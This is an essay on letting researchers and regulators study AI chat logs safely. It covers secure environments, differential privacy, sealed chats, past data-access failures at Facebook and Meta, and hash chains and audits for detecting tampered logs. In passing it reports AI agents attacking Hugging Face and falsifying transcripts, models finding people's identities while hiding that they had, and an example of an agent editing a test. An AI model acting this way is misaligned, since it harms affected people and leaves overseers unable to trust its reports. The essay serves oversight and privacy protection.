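A secure environment may be a locked room or, more often, a remote desktop with no internet connection, no printing and no way to copy text to another computer. Before a researcher takes out a table or chart, a trained checker examines it for anything that could identify someone. National statistics offices have run systems like this for years for tax, health and other records.

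Having researchers view logs on a remote screen protects against copying much better than against curiosity about the people in them. It cannot stop a researcher from remembering a striking story or recognising a cousin, so the rules also need penalties for trying to identify anyone. A researcher can also photograph the screen with a phone, which is an argument for a supervised room when the records are especially sensitive.

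Researchers need an AI model to help read chat logs, which creates a risk that tax records do not have. An agent with web access could leak a user's words from the protected environment by sending them to a search engine. It might do so without being asked to identify anybody. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question about them. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of these tests, and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rates to 7% and zero, with a modest loss of usefulness.

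The model should therefore run inside the environment and have no internet connection. That will not remove the risk entirely, since the models in Wen and Li's test recognised some people from memory. Telling a model not to identify anyone is also not enough on its own. When Wen and Li gave that instruction to models with web search, many withheld the name in their answers, but in 37% of those cases they had already found it.

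### Sending the code to the data

Researchers can study records without reading them by sending the data holder a program to run. With OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on patients' records, researchers write their code using made-up records. The system then runs it on the real ones and returns checked tables and charts. The public can see the code and a list of every run.

An AI company could similarly run a university's classifier over a million chats and return the number it flagged. This gives users more privacy than a secure environment because the company does not have to show anyone their conversations. It works well when the question is already defined. But a researcher who has never seen a real delusional conversation will write a poor classifier for detecting them, and made-up examples may not show her what she has missed.

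The results still need checking, because a program can hide private text in them. For example, it could convert each letter of a conversation into a number and present the numbers as a table of counts.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits mathematically how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A procedure *M* takes a dataset, adds random noise and publishes a result. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*:

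Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) controls how much one person's records can affect the result. If ε is 1, including those records can make any result at most about 2.7 (e^ε) times as likely. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit and should be far less than one divided by the number of people in the data.

Suppose a company finds 200 conversations in which its chatbot encouraged self-harm. It can add Laplace noise to the count before publishing it. This noise is a random number that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. The probability of noise *x* is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where the scale *b* sets the spread. If one person's conversations can change the count by at most Δ, including them can change the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting *b* = Δ/ε makes that limit e^ε, which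 meets the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × Δ/ε. With ε = 1, it depends entirely on how many conversations one user may add to the count:

| Most conversations one user can add | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains the published figure 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 197 to 203 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 185 to 215 |
| 50 | 71 | 50 to 350 |

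With one conversation per user, the noise is negligible. A count of 200 from a random sample already varies by about 14 through chance, and the noise would raise that only to 14.2. With 50 conversations per user, the noise makes the published figure nearly useless.

The company could cap the number of conversations it counts from each user, but this can distort studies of misuse. If the 200 cases came from ten accounts with 20 conversations each, a cap of five would reduce the count to 50 before the company added any noise. It would do better to publish the number of accounts, about ten, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.4.

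Each additional question also weakens the protection. If a company wants to answer 100 questions about the same users with a total ε of 1, the simplest method gives each answer an ε of 0.01. The noise added to each answer then has a standard deviation of 141, even if every user contributes only one conversation. Because the total ε is limited, a regulator would have to decide which researchers could use it.

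Differential privacy is therefore a good way to publish how common something is, but it cannot be used to let someone read a conversation. Let *S* be the set of results that contain a particular user's private chat. If her records are not in the data, the probability of such a result is practically zero. If they are included, the formula limits the probability to about δ, so a procedure that shows her chat to a researcher breaks the guarantee.

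Research on misalignment often begins with reading logs. Moore and colleagues had to read the logs of people with delusions to define the behaviours they then counted, and METR learned from the reasoning of OpenAI's agents why they had attacked Hugging Face. A sensible arrangement is to let a few people read a small sample in a secure environment, then run their classifier on the full logs and publish the counts with noise added.

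### Dangerous and valuable text

Internal run logs need few of these privacy measures, but they can still expose secrets. In the Hugging Face case, anyone who obtained the agents' messages early enough could have used the working credentials in them.

Usage logs can also contain dangerous text. Prompts that got past a model's safeguards are useful to both researchers and attackers because they reveal the model's weaknesses. Publishing a prompt does less harm once the company has blocked it, although it may still work on other companies' models or on an open-weight model that nobody can update. Chats about biological weapons may always be dangerous to publish. A researcher who wants to know whether the model gave real help does not always need to see its answer. A government laboratory could grade the answer and share only the grade.

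Competitors might want logs to copy a model. They can already collect its answers by paying for access and sending their own prompts, even if the terms of use forbid it, but they cannot buy the range of requests that real customers make or the reasoning that the company hides. The Berkeley team that trained Llama to imitate ChatGPT used 70,000 conversations, and the New York sample is almost 300 times as large. A company could use this to argue against any sample big enough to measure rare events. Keeping the logs in a secure environment deals with most of the risk, since a competitor would need a copy of the text to train a model.

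Hidden reasoning is the hardest case because misalignment researchers need it most. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' raw chain of thought from users since 2024, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. The reasoning can reveal how a company trained a model, and a rival could train its own model on it. METR's terms let outsiders read the reasoning but protected these secrets by limiting how much they could quote.

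Stored logs are also a target. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues) describes two leaks. In 2024, the chatbot company WotNot exposed more than 340,000 files of chat logs on an unprotected cloud system. In 2025, researchers found that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records.

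Extra copies increase this danger. If every store has a 1% chance of a breach each year, one store has about a 5% chance over five years. If 20 universities each keep a copy, the chance that at least one leaks in that time is about 63%. Bringing researchers to one well-protected store is therefore safer than sending out copies, even if each university is as careful as the company.

### Chats the provider cannot read

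Some of these problems disappear if the company never has a readable log. Meta's WhatsApp mode is the first mass-market chatbot to work this way, according to Christakis. Such systems use processors that encrypt their working memory so that even the people who run the computer can't read it. The user's phone requests proof of what software the server is running. If the proof matches software the phone is set to accept, the phone encrypts the message so that only the protected part of the server can open it. The model answers inside that protected part, and the server keeps no record. The user still has to trust the hardware and whoever checked the software.

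Purely mathematical methods also allow computing on encrypted messages, but Pham and colleagues consider them too slow for normal use. They also note that protected hardware works only with certain models or providers.

Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, proposed a broader approach called "Sealed Mode", a separate space for chats about subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising. It would delete them quickly, let staff read them only in exceptional cases, keep what it learned from them about the user apart from its other records, and have outsiders review its access controls. Unlike Meta's system, this would leave the company some ability to investigate a serious case.

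A right of access is of little use when no company can read the chat. If a vetted researcher requested the chat, the company could truthfully object that it did not have the data. A user could not get a copy from the company under the GDPR either, but she could donate any history still on her phone.

Lawmakers could require the protected hardware to run an approved classifier and release only noisy counts. Researchers would learn how often the classifier raised an alarm but could not read the conversations to count the false alarms. They might estimate that number from donated chats if the donors resembled other users. Such a system would not help police or incident investigators.

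That loss may well be worth accepting when someone asks about an abortion or a psychiatric diagnosis. The case for sealing is weaker for agents that send emails or change files, because they can harm people who never agreed to use them. Agents may also be harder to seal, since they have to contact outside services, which can keep their own records.

### The people who already read chats

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rate the answers to help OpenAI improve them, for instance by making ChatGPT flatter users less. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not imagine a contractor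 reading them.

The reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows where the user may live and what they have used the chatbot for. Similar clues made the AOL searches traceable. OpenAI cleans the chats with Privacy Filter but warns in its documentation that the tool does not guarantee anonymity. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers, and Constantin adds that it does so for users who switch the setting on.

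A company that considers its redaction good enough for hundreds of contractors cannot easily object that it is too weak for a few vetted outside researchers in a secure environment. The researchers would face ethical review and would have less reason than the company to play down what they found.

Companies already let contractors read logs, but that doesn't make the practice acceptable or defeat the privacy objection to letting researchers read them too. Every extra reader adds some risk, and users may object to both groups. Contractors work to improve a service that the users chose, while a researcher may be investigating the users themselves.

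Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each judge 30 hypothetical cases of someone sharing their chats. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal information made people more comfortable with the sharing. Neither the recipient (a university, a hospital or a large technology company) nor the purpose had a detectable effect. Researchers therefore cannot assume that users will trust them more than OpenAI's contractors.

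Better notice would help with both groups. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. Google already warns Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", and the warning could also mention approved researchers. Letting users opt out is harder to reconcile with research on misuse, because people committing fraud would be especially likely to do so.

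## How access can be gamed, and how it can be checked

Privacy rules protect users only if the people who read their chats keep their promises, and research is only as reliable as the logs a company supplies. Most documented failures come from social media, where researchers have been asking for data for longer.

### How a company can shape the record

The simplest way to avoid questions about a log is not to keep it. Companies that study harm on their own services have the same incentive to discard their results, because a court may later ask for them. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), a former Meta employee's written answers to the US Senate, refers to an allegation by whistleblowers that Meta erased data on child grooming. Sattizahn calls Meta's public responses to the allegation dishonest.

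A company with full logs can give outsiders a partial view. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, X has refused most researchers' requests for public posts, and OpenAI heavily redacted the first ChatGPT logs it gave the newspapers suing it. Companies usually give reasons for these limits, and some of the reasons are good. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is protecting its customers or itself, so a rule that requires proof of bad faith will seldom work.

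### The flawed Facebook dataset

An honest mistake can do as much damage as deliberate manipulation. Social Science One, which academics founded in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal to get Facebook data to researchers, released its main dataset in February 2020. Its founders, King and Persily, said it contained more than 10 trillion numbers showing what kinds of people had viewed, shared or reacted to 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times.

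In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that a dataset Facebook had given researchers covered only about half of its American users. Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had just published, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook blamed a technical error.

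Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an *Addendum to* their earlier study, repeated their analysis with the corrected data:

| Source | Fake news as a share of clicks on Facebook, December 2018 |
|---|---|
| A representative panel of internet users | 2.5% |
| Social Science One, corrected | 7% |
| Social Science One, original | 10% |

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that it was unintentional. A rule that Facebook had disclosed caused a larger distortion, roughly tripling the apparent rate of fake news. The dataset excluded links with 100 or fewer public shares. People who see a link are more likely to share it publicly if it is fake news, so fake news was overrepresented among the links that remained.

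AI companies could mislead researchers in the same way without hiding anything. If a company supplied only conversations with at least 50 messages, the sample would probably contain far too many delusional spirals, which tend to run long.

### Changing the product during a study

Meta, which owns Facebook, ran several experiments with academics around the 2020 US election. In one, from 24 September to 23 December, some users saw posts in date order while others kept Facebook's usual ranking. The academics reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so Facebook's algorithm appeared to reduce misinformation.

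But Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used the Social Science One links to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of the reported reduction in untrustworthy content. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the date-ordered feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts from the ranked feed, it would have contained about 78 without them, so the usual algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22% instead of about 41%. This probably overstates the problem, since the changes overlapped with only about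 seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

Outsiders cannot do much better than this because Meta has not published the full list of changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Meta withdrew several in late November and early December, so the experiment's baseline feed may have changed more than once.

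The academics stand by their results, and they had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different ones. González-Bailón and Lazer, who defend the collaboration in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), agree that companies have too much power over data, but deny that it gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. The critics' *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. This objection is strong whoever is right about the rest, because a reader could not have known that the baseline had changed.

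There is no sign that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but later evidence confirms that the changes had a large effect. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) studied 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022. During the emergency period, highly partisan links lost twice as much reach as usual, and reputable sources gained much more.

The dispute has continued with a new paper from the same project, which found no change in beliefs or attitudes when Meta removed posts by sources known to spread falsehoods from the feeds of about 8,000 volunteers. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls it good science but points out that the comparison group also used a feed that Meta had cleaned up. The study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's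 fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, and treated everything they missed as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. A study of chats that relied on a company's own safety flags would likewise treat any harmful chats the company missed as safe.

An AI company can change how its product behaves at once by editing a system prompt or filter. If a regulator announced in January that it would sample conversations from March, the company could tighten its filters on 1 March and relax them on 1 April. The regulator could reduce this risk by sampling a period that ended before the announcement and requiring a dated list of changes to models, prompts and filters.

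### Cambridge Analytica and dishonest requesters

Cambridge Analytica sold voter profiles to political campaigns. In 2014 it wanted to predict Americans' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. It first approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge University academic who had collected suitable data for research. He refused, citing data protection, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Another Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, offered to do the work.

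Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's decision in the case, describes how Kogan set up a company and adapted an app from his university laboratory. Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, SCL Elections, paid more than $500,000 in costs. The app offered people a few dollars to take a survey and share their Facebook data. Half of the participants initially refused to share it, so the app began to display a promise that it would not download their names "or any other identifiable information". It then collected their Facebook ID numbers, which lead straight to their profiles. Up to 270,000 Americans used the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends without asking them.

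Facebook did not vet Kogan as a researcher, because at the time its systems let ordinary app developers collect data on users' friends. The table shows what a system like the DSA's might have changed.

| What happened | Would vetting have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Kogan worked at a respected university | No, he would have passed this test |
| A political consultancy paid the costs | Yes, if he had declared it |
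| The app took data on users' friends | Probably, because applicants must show that they need the data |
| Kogan's company gave the data to its client | Only if the data had been in a secure environment |
| Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had deleted the data, but copies survived | No |

The funding rule is weaker than it looks because it relies on the applicant's honesty. Times Higher Education's *Watchdog wants university data review in Cambridge Analytica probe* reports that, according to the regulator's evidence, Kogan was already in contact with SCL Elections when he approached Facebook with his Cambridge credentials. A regulator could have found his company in Britain's public register, but the register would not have shown who its client was.

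The best argument for secure environments is that copies of the data survived. In a letter to a member of Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported finding data in various Gmail accounts and evidence that people had shared it with staff at several organisations, including the University of Toronto. Cambridge Analytica's parent group had also been drawing up plans to move its data abroad to escape the regulator.

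Chat logs would be more useful to a political consultancy than page likes, since many people tell a chatbot directly what they think and fear. A rival AI company might want the same logs to train its own model. A foreign government could fund a university team to study "extremism" among its exiles in Europe, and the team could have an ethics certificate and a good security plan. A secure environment would stop the team from taking the chats away, but the government could use even a table of topics by city to work out where to look. The regulator should therefore consider who could use the results, as well as who will see the data.

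One dishonest requester can also make access harder for everyone else. Burnat and Davidson traced social media companies' restrictions on researchers to the years after this scandal, and found that the companies kept giving commercial partners extensive access.

### What users stop typing

People may avoid a conversation if they think a stranger might read it. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by a fifth or more, according to the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Penney's study is about government spying, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to supervised research. No comparable measurement for chatbots seems to exist.

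A similar reaction among chatbot users would distort research. If a notice about researchers' access led 30% of the ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning to stop mentioning it, OpenAI's estimate would fall from 0.15% of weekly users to about 0.1%. Someone could mistake that fall for an improvement in users' mental health. The greater harm would be to people who no longer asked for help. Fraudsters might move to an open-weight model.

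OpenAI could measure the effect without anyone reading a chat. From January 2027, vetted researchers can request data about risks in the EU, so the company could compare the share of conversations about suicide or illness in the EU and in Britain before and after that date. If the share fell only in the EU, the new access would be a likely cause, especially if the fall followed publicity about the access.

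### Letting the outsider draw the sample

A company that picks the conversations can leave out embarrassing ones. An outsider can prevent this if the two sides act in the right order:

1. The company lists the identification numbers of all conversations in the chosen period, without their text, and gives the regulator a copy.
2. The researcher then draws numbers at random, using something that nobody could have predicted, such as that evening's lottery result, to start the random number generator.
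3. The company supplies those conversations and explains each one it can't supply.

If the draw came before the company submitted its list, the company could remove awkward conversations from the list. Even if the list came first, the company could submit an incomplete one, but donated logs can help catch this. Suppose 300 users each donate one conversation after the company has submitted its list. If the company had left out 1% of conversations at random, there would be a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one of the 300 was missing from the list. If it had left out only conversations with fraudsters, logs donated by ordinary users would probably not reveal the omission.

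Donated records can also test a company's published figures. In 2021 Facebook published lists of its most widely viewed content, based on how many people had seen each item. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) instead counted how often links appeared in the feeds of 1,315 volunteers. Many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news. Both sets of results could be right, because a site can reach fewer people but appear in their feeds every day. The comparison showed that Facebook's choice of measure affected which content looked most popular.

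Like the donated collections of chats, a panel of that size is too small to check figures for rare events.

### Fingerprinting logs

A company can also alter records before anyone asks for them. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a number that a program calculates from a text, and changing the text changes the number. In a chain, the program calculates each record's hash from the record and the previous hash, so a change to one record also changes all the later hashes.

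The example below uses a formula that readers can check by hand. To get a record's fingerprint, it adds the values of the record's letters (a = 1, b = 2 and so on) to seven times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last three digits.

| Record of what an agent did | Letters add up to | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| open test | 114 | 114 + (7 × 0) = 114 | 114 |
| edit test | 102 | 102 + (7 × 114) = 900 | 900 |
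| run test | 117 | 117 + (7 × 900) = 6,417 | 417 |

The company sends the last fingerprint, 417, to a regulator that night. Months later it wants to hide that its agent edited the test, so it changes the second record to "read test". The letters now add up to 92, the second fingerprint becomes 890 and the third becomes 347. The regulator repeats the calculation, gets 347 instead of 417, and knows that someone has altered the log. If the company had deleted the second record, the last fingerprint would have been 915.

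The regulator must receive the fingerprint early, because a company that kept it to itself could alter a record and recalculate the whole chain. The formula must also be much stronger than this one, which gives "edit test" and "tide test" the same fingerprint. With a standard hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Users' right to delete their chats complicates this, but the company can build the chain from a separate hash of each record. When a user deletes a chat, the company can erase the text and keep the hash, so the chain still works and outsiders can see that a record once existed. The company should also mix a secret random number into each hash and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message such as "I am pregnant" and check whether its hash matches.

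A hash chain shows only that a record has not changed since the company wrote it. In the Hugging Face case, a chain would have preserved the transcripts that OpenAI's agents had falsified. A separate program that the agents cannot reach should therefore record what they do.

A chain also cannot reveal records that the company never made. If the company switches logging off for an hour, the next record follows the last one and the chain shows no gap. An investigator needs records held by someone else, such as a cloud company's bill or the log of a service that the agent used. If the bill covers 10,000 requests and the company's log contains 9,200, the company has 800 requests to explain. When a company runs an agent entirely on its own computers, there may be no outside record to compare with the log.

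### Penalties for false statements

The law can cover some of what these checks miss. It could require a company to provide a signed statement of which logs it kept, which it deleted and when it switched logging off, and make a named executive responsible for the statement's accuracy. California's SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the DSA allows fines of up to 1% of annual turnover for misleading answers to the Commission.

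The size of the fine matters because most lies about missing records will probably go undiscovered. If a lie saves a company $50 million and has a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine must exceed $500 million for lying to lose money on average. That is 500 times SB 53's maximum. The risks of prosecution and a damaged reputation also deter lying, but a company facing a large lawsuit might still lie.

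Fines can also fail against requesters who cannot pay them. The ICO would have fined SCL Elections heavily, but the company was insolvent and its creditors would have borne the cost. Kogan's company had dissolved in 2017. Facebook, which could afford to pay, paid the FTC $5 billion in a related case. Any penalty for misusing logs should therefore also apply to the researchers personally and to the university that vouched for them.

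### Detecting a substituted answer

When auditors put their own questions to a model, the company could send back false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what an auditor would need to detect this. They trained 1,500 models to sort invented data into two classes. Each model had fewer than 900 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have billions. For each honest answer, the researchers produced a manipulated one by running the model on a different input and presenting the result as the answer to the original question. They chose inputs that reversed the answer but kept the model's confidence about the same.

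They then trained a detector on about 1,050 of the models and tested it on about 240 others. A score of 0.5 means the detector did no better than guessing, and 1 means it separated honest and manipulated answers perfectly. These are approximate averages across different amounts of data and different sizes of detector:

| What the auditor can see | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score behind it, which shows the model's confidence | 0.58 |
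| Also the last of the model's three internal layers | 0.64 |
| Also the middle layer | 0.64 |
| Also the first layer | 0.69 |

When the detector had only the answers, no amount of data or computing helped, because a substituted "yes" is identical to an honest one. When it had more than the answers, adding questions helped, up to about 100 per model. Detection also depends on how careful the cheat is. When Goyal and colleagues used cruder substitutes, the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

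The study did not test logs and mentions them only as a possible addition in future work. Its finding that an edited answer can look as natural as the original probably applies to transcripts too. An auditor with access to the same version of the model could calculate how likely it was to write each logged answer and investigate the least likely ones, but the company would have to keep old versions available. This method would not find missing records, which the experiment did not cover because every question received an answer.

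The detector had also learned from many labelled examples of the same trick, which real auditors would not have. In a separate test, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With the most data and full access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.
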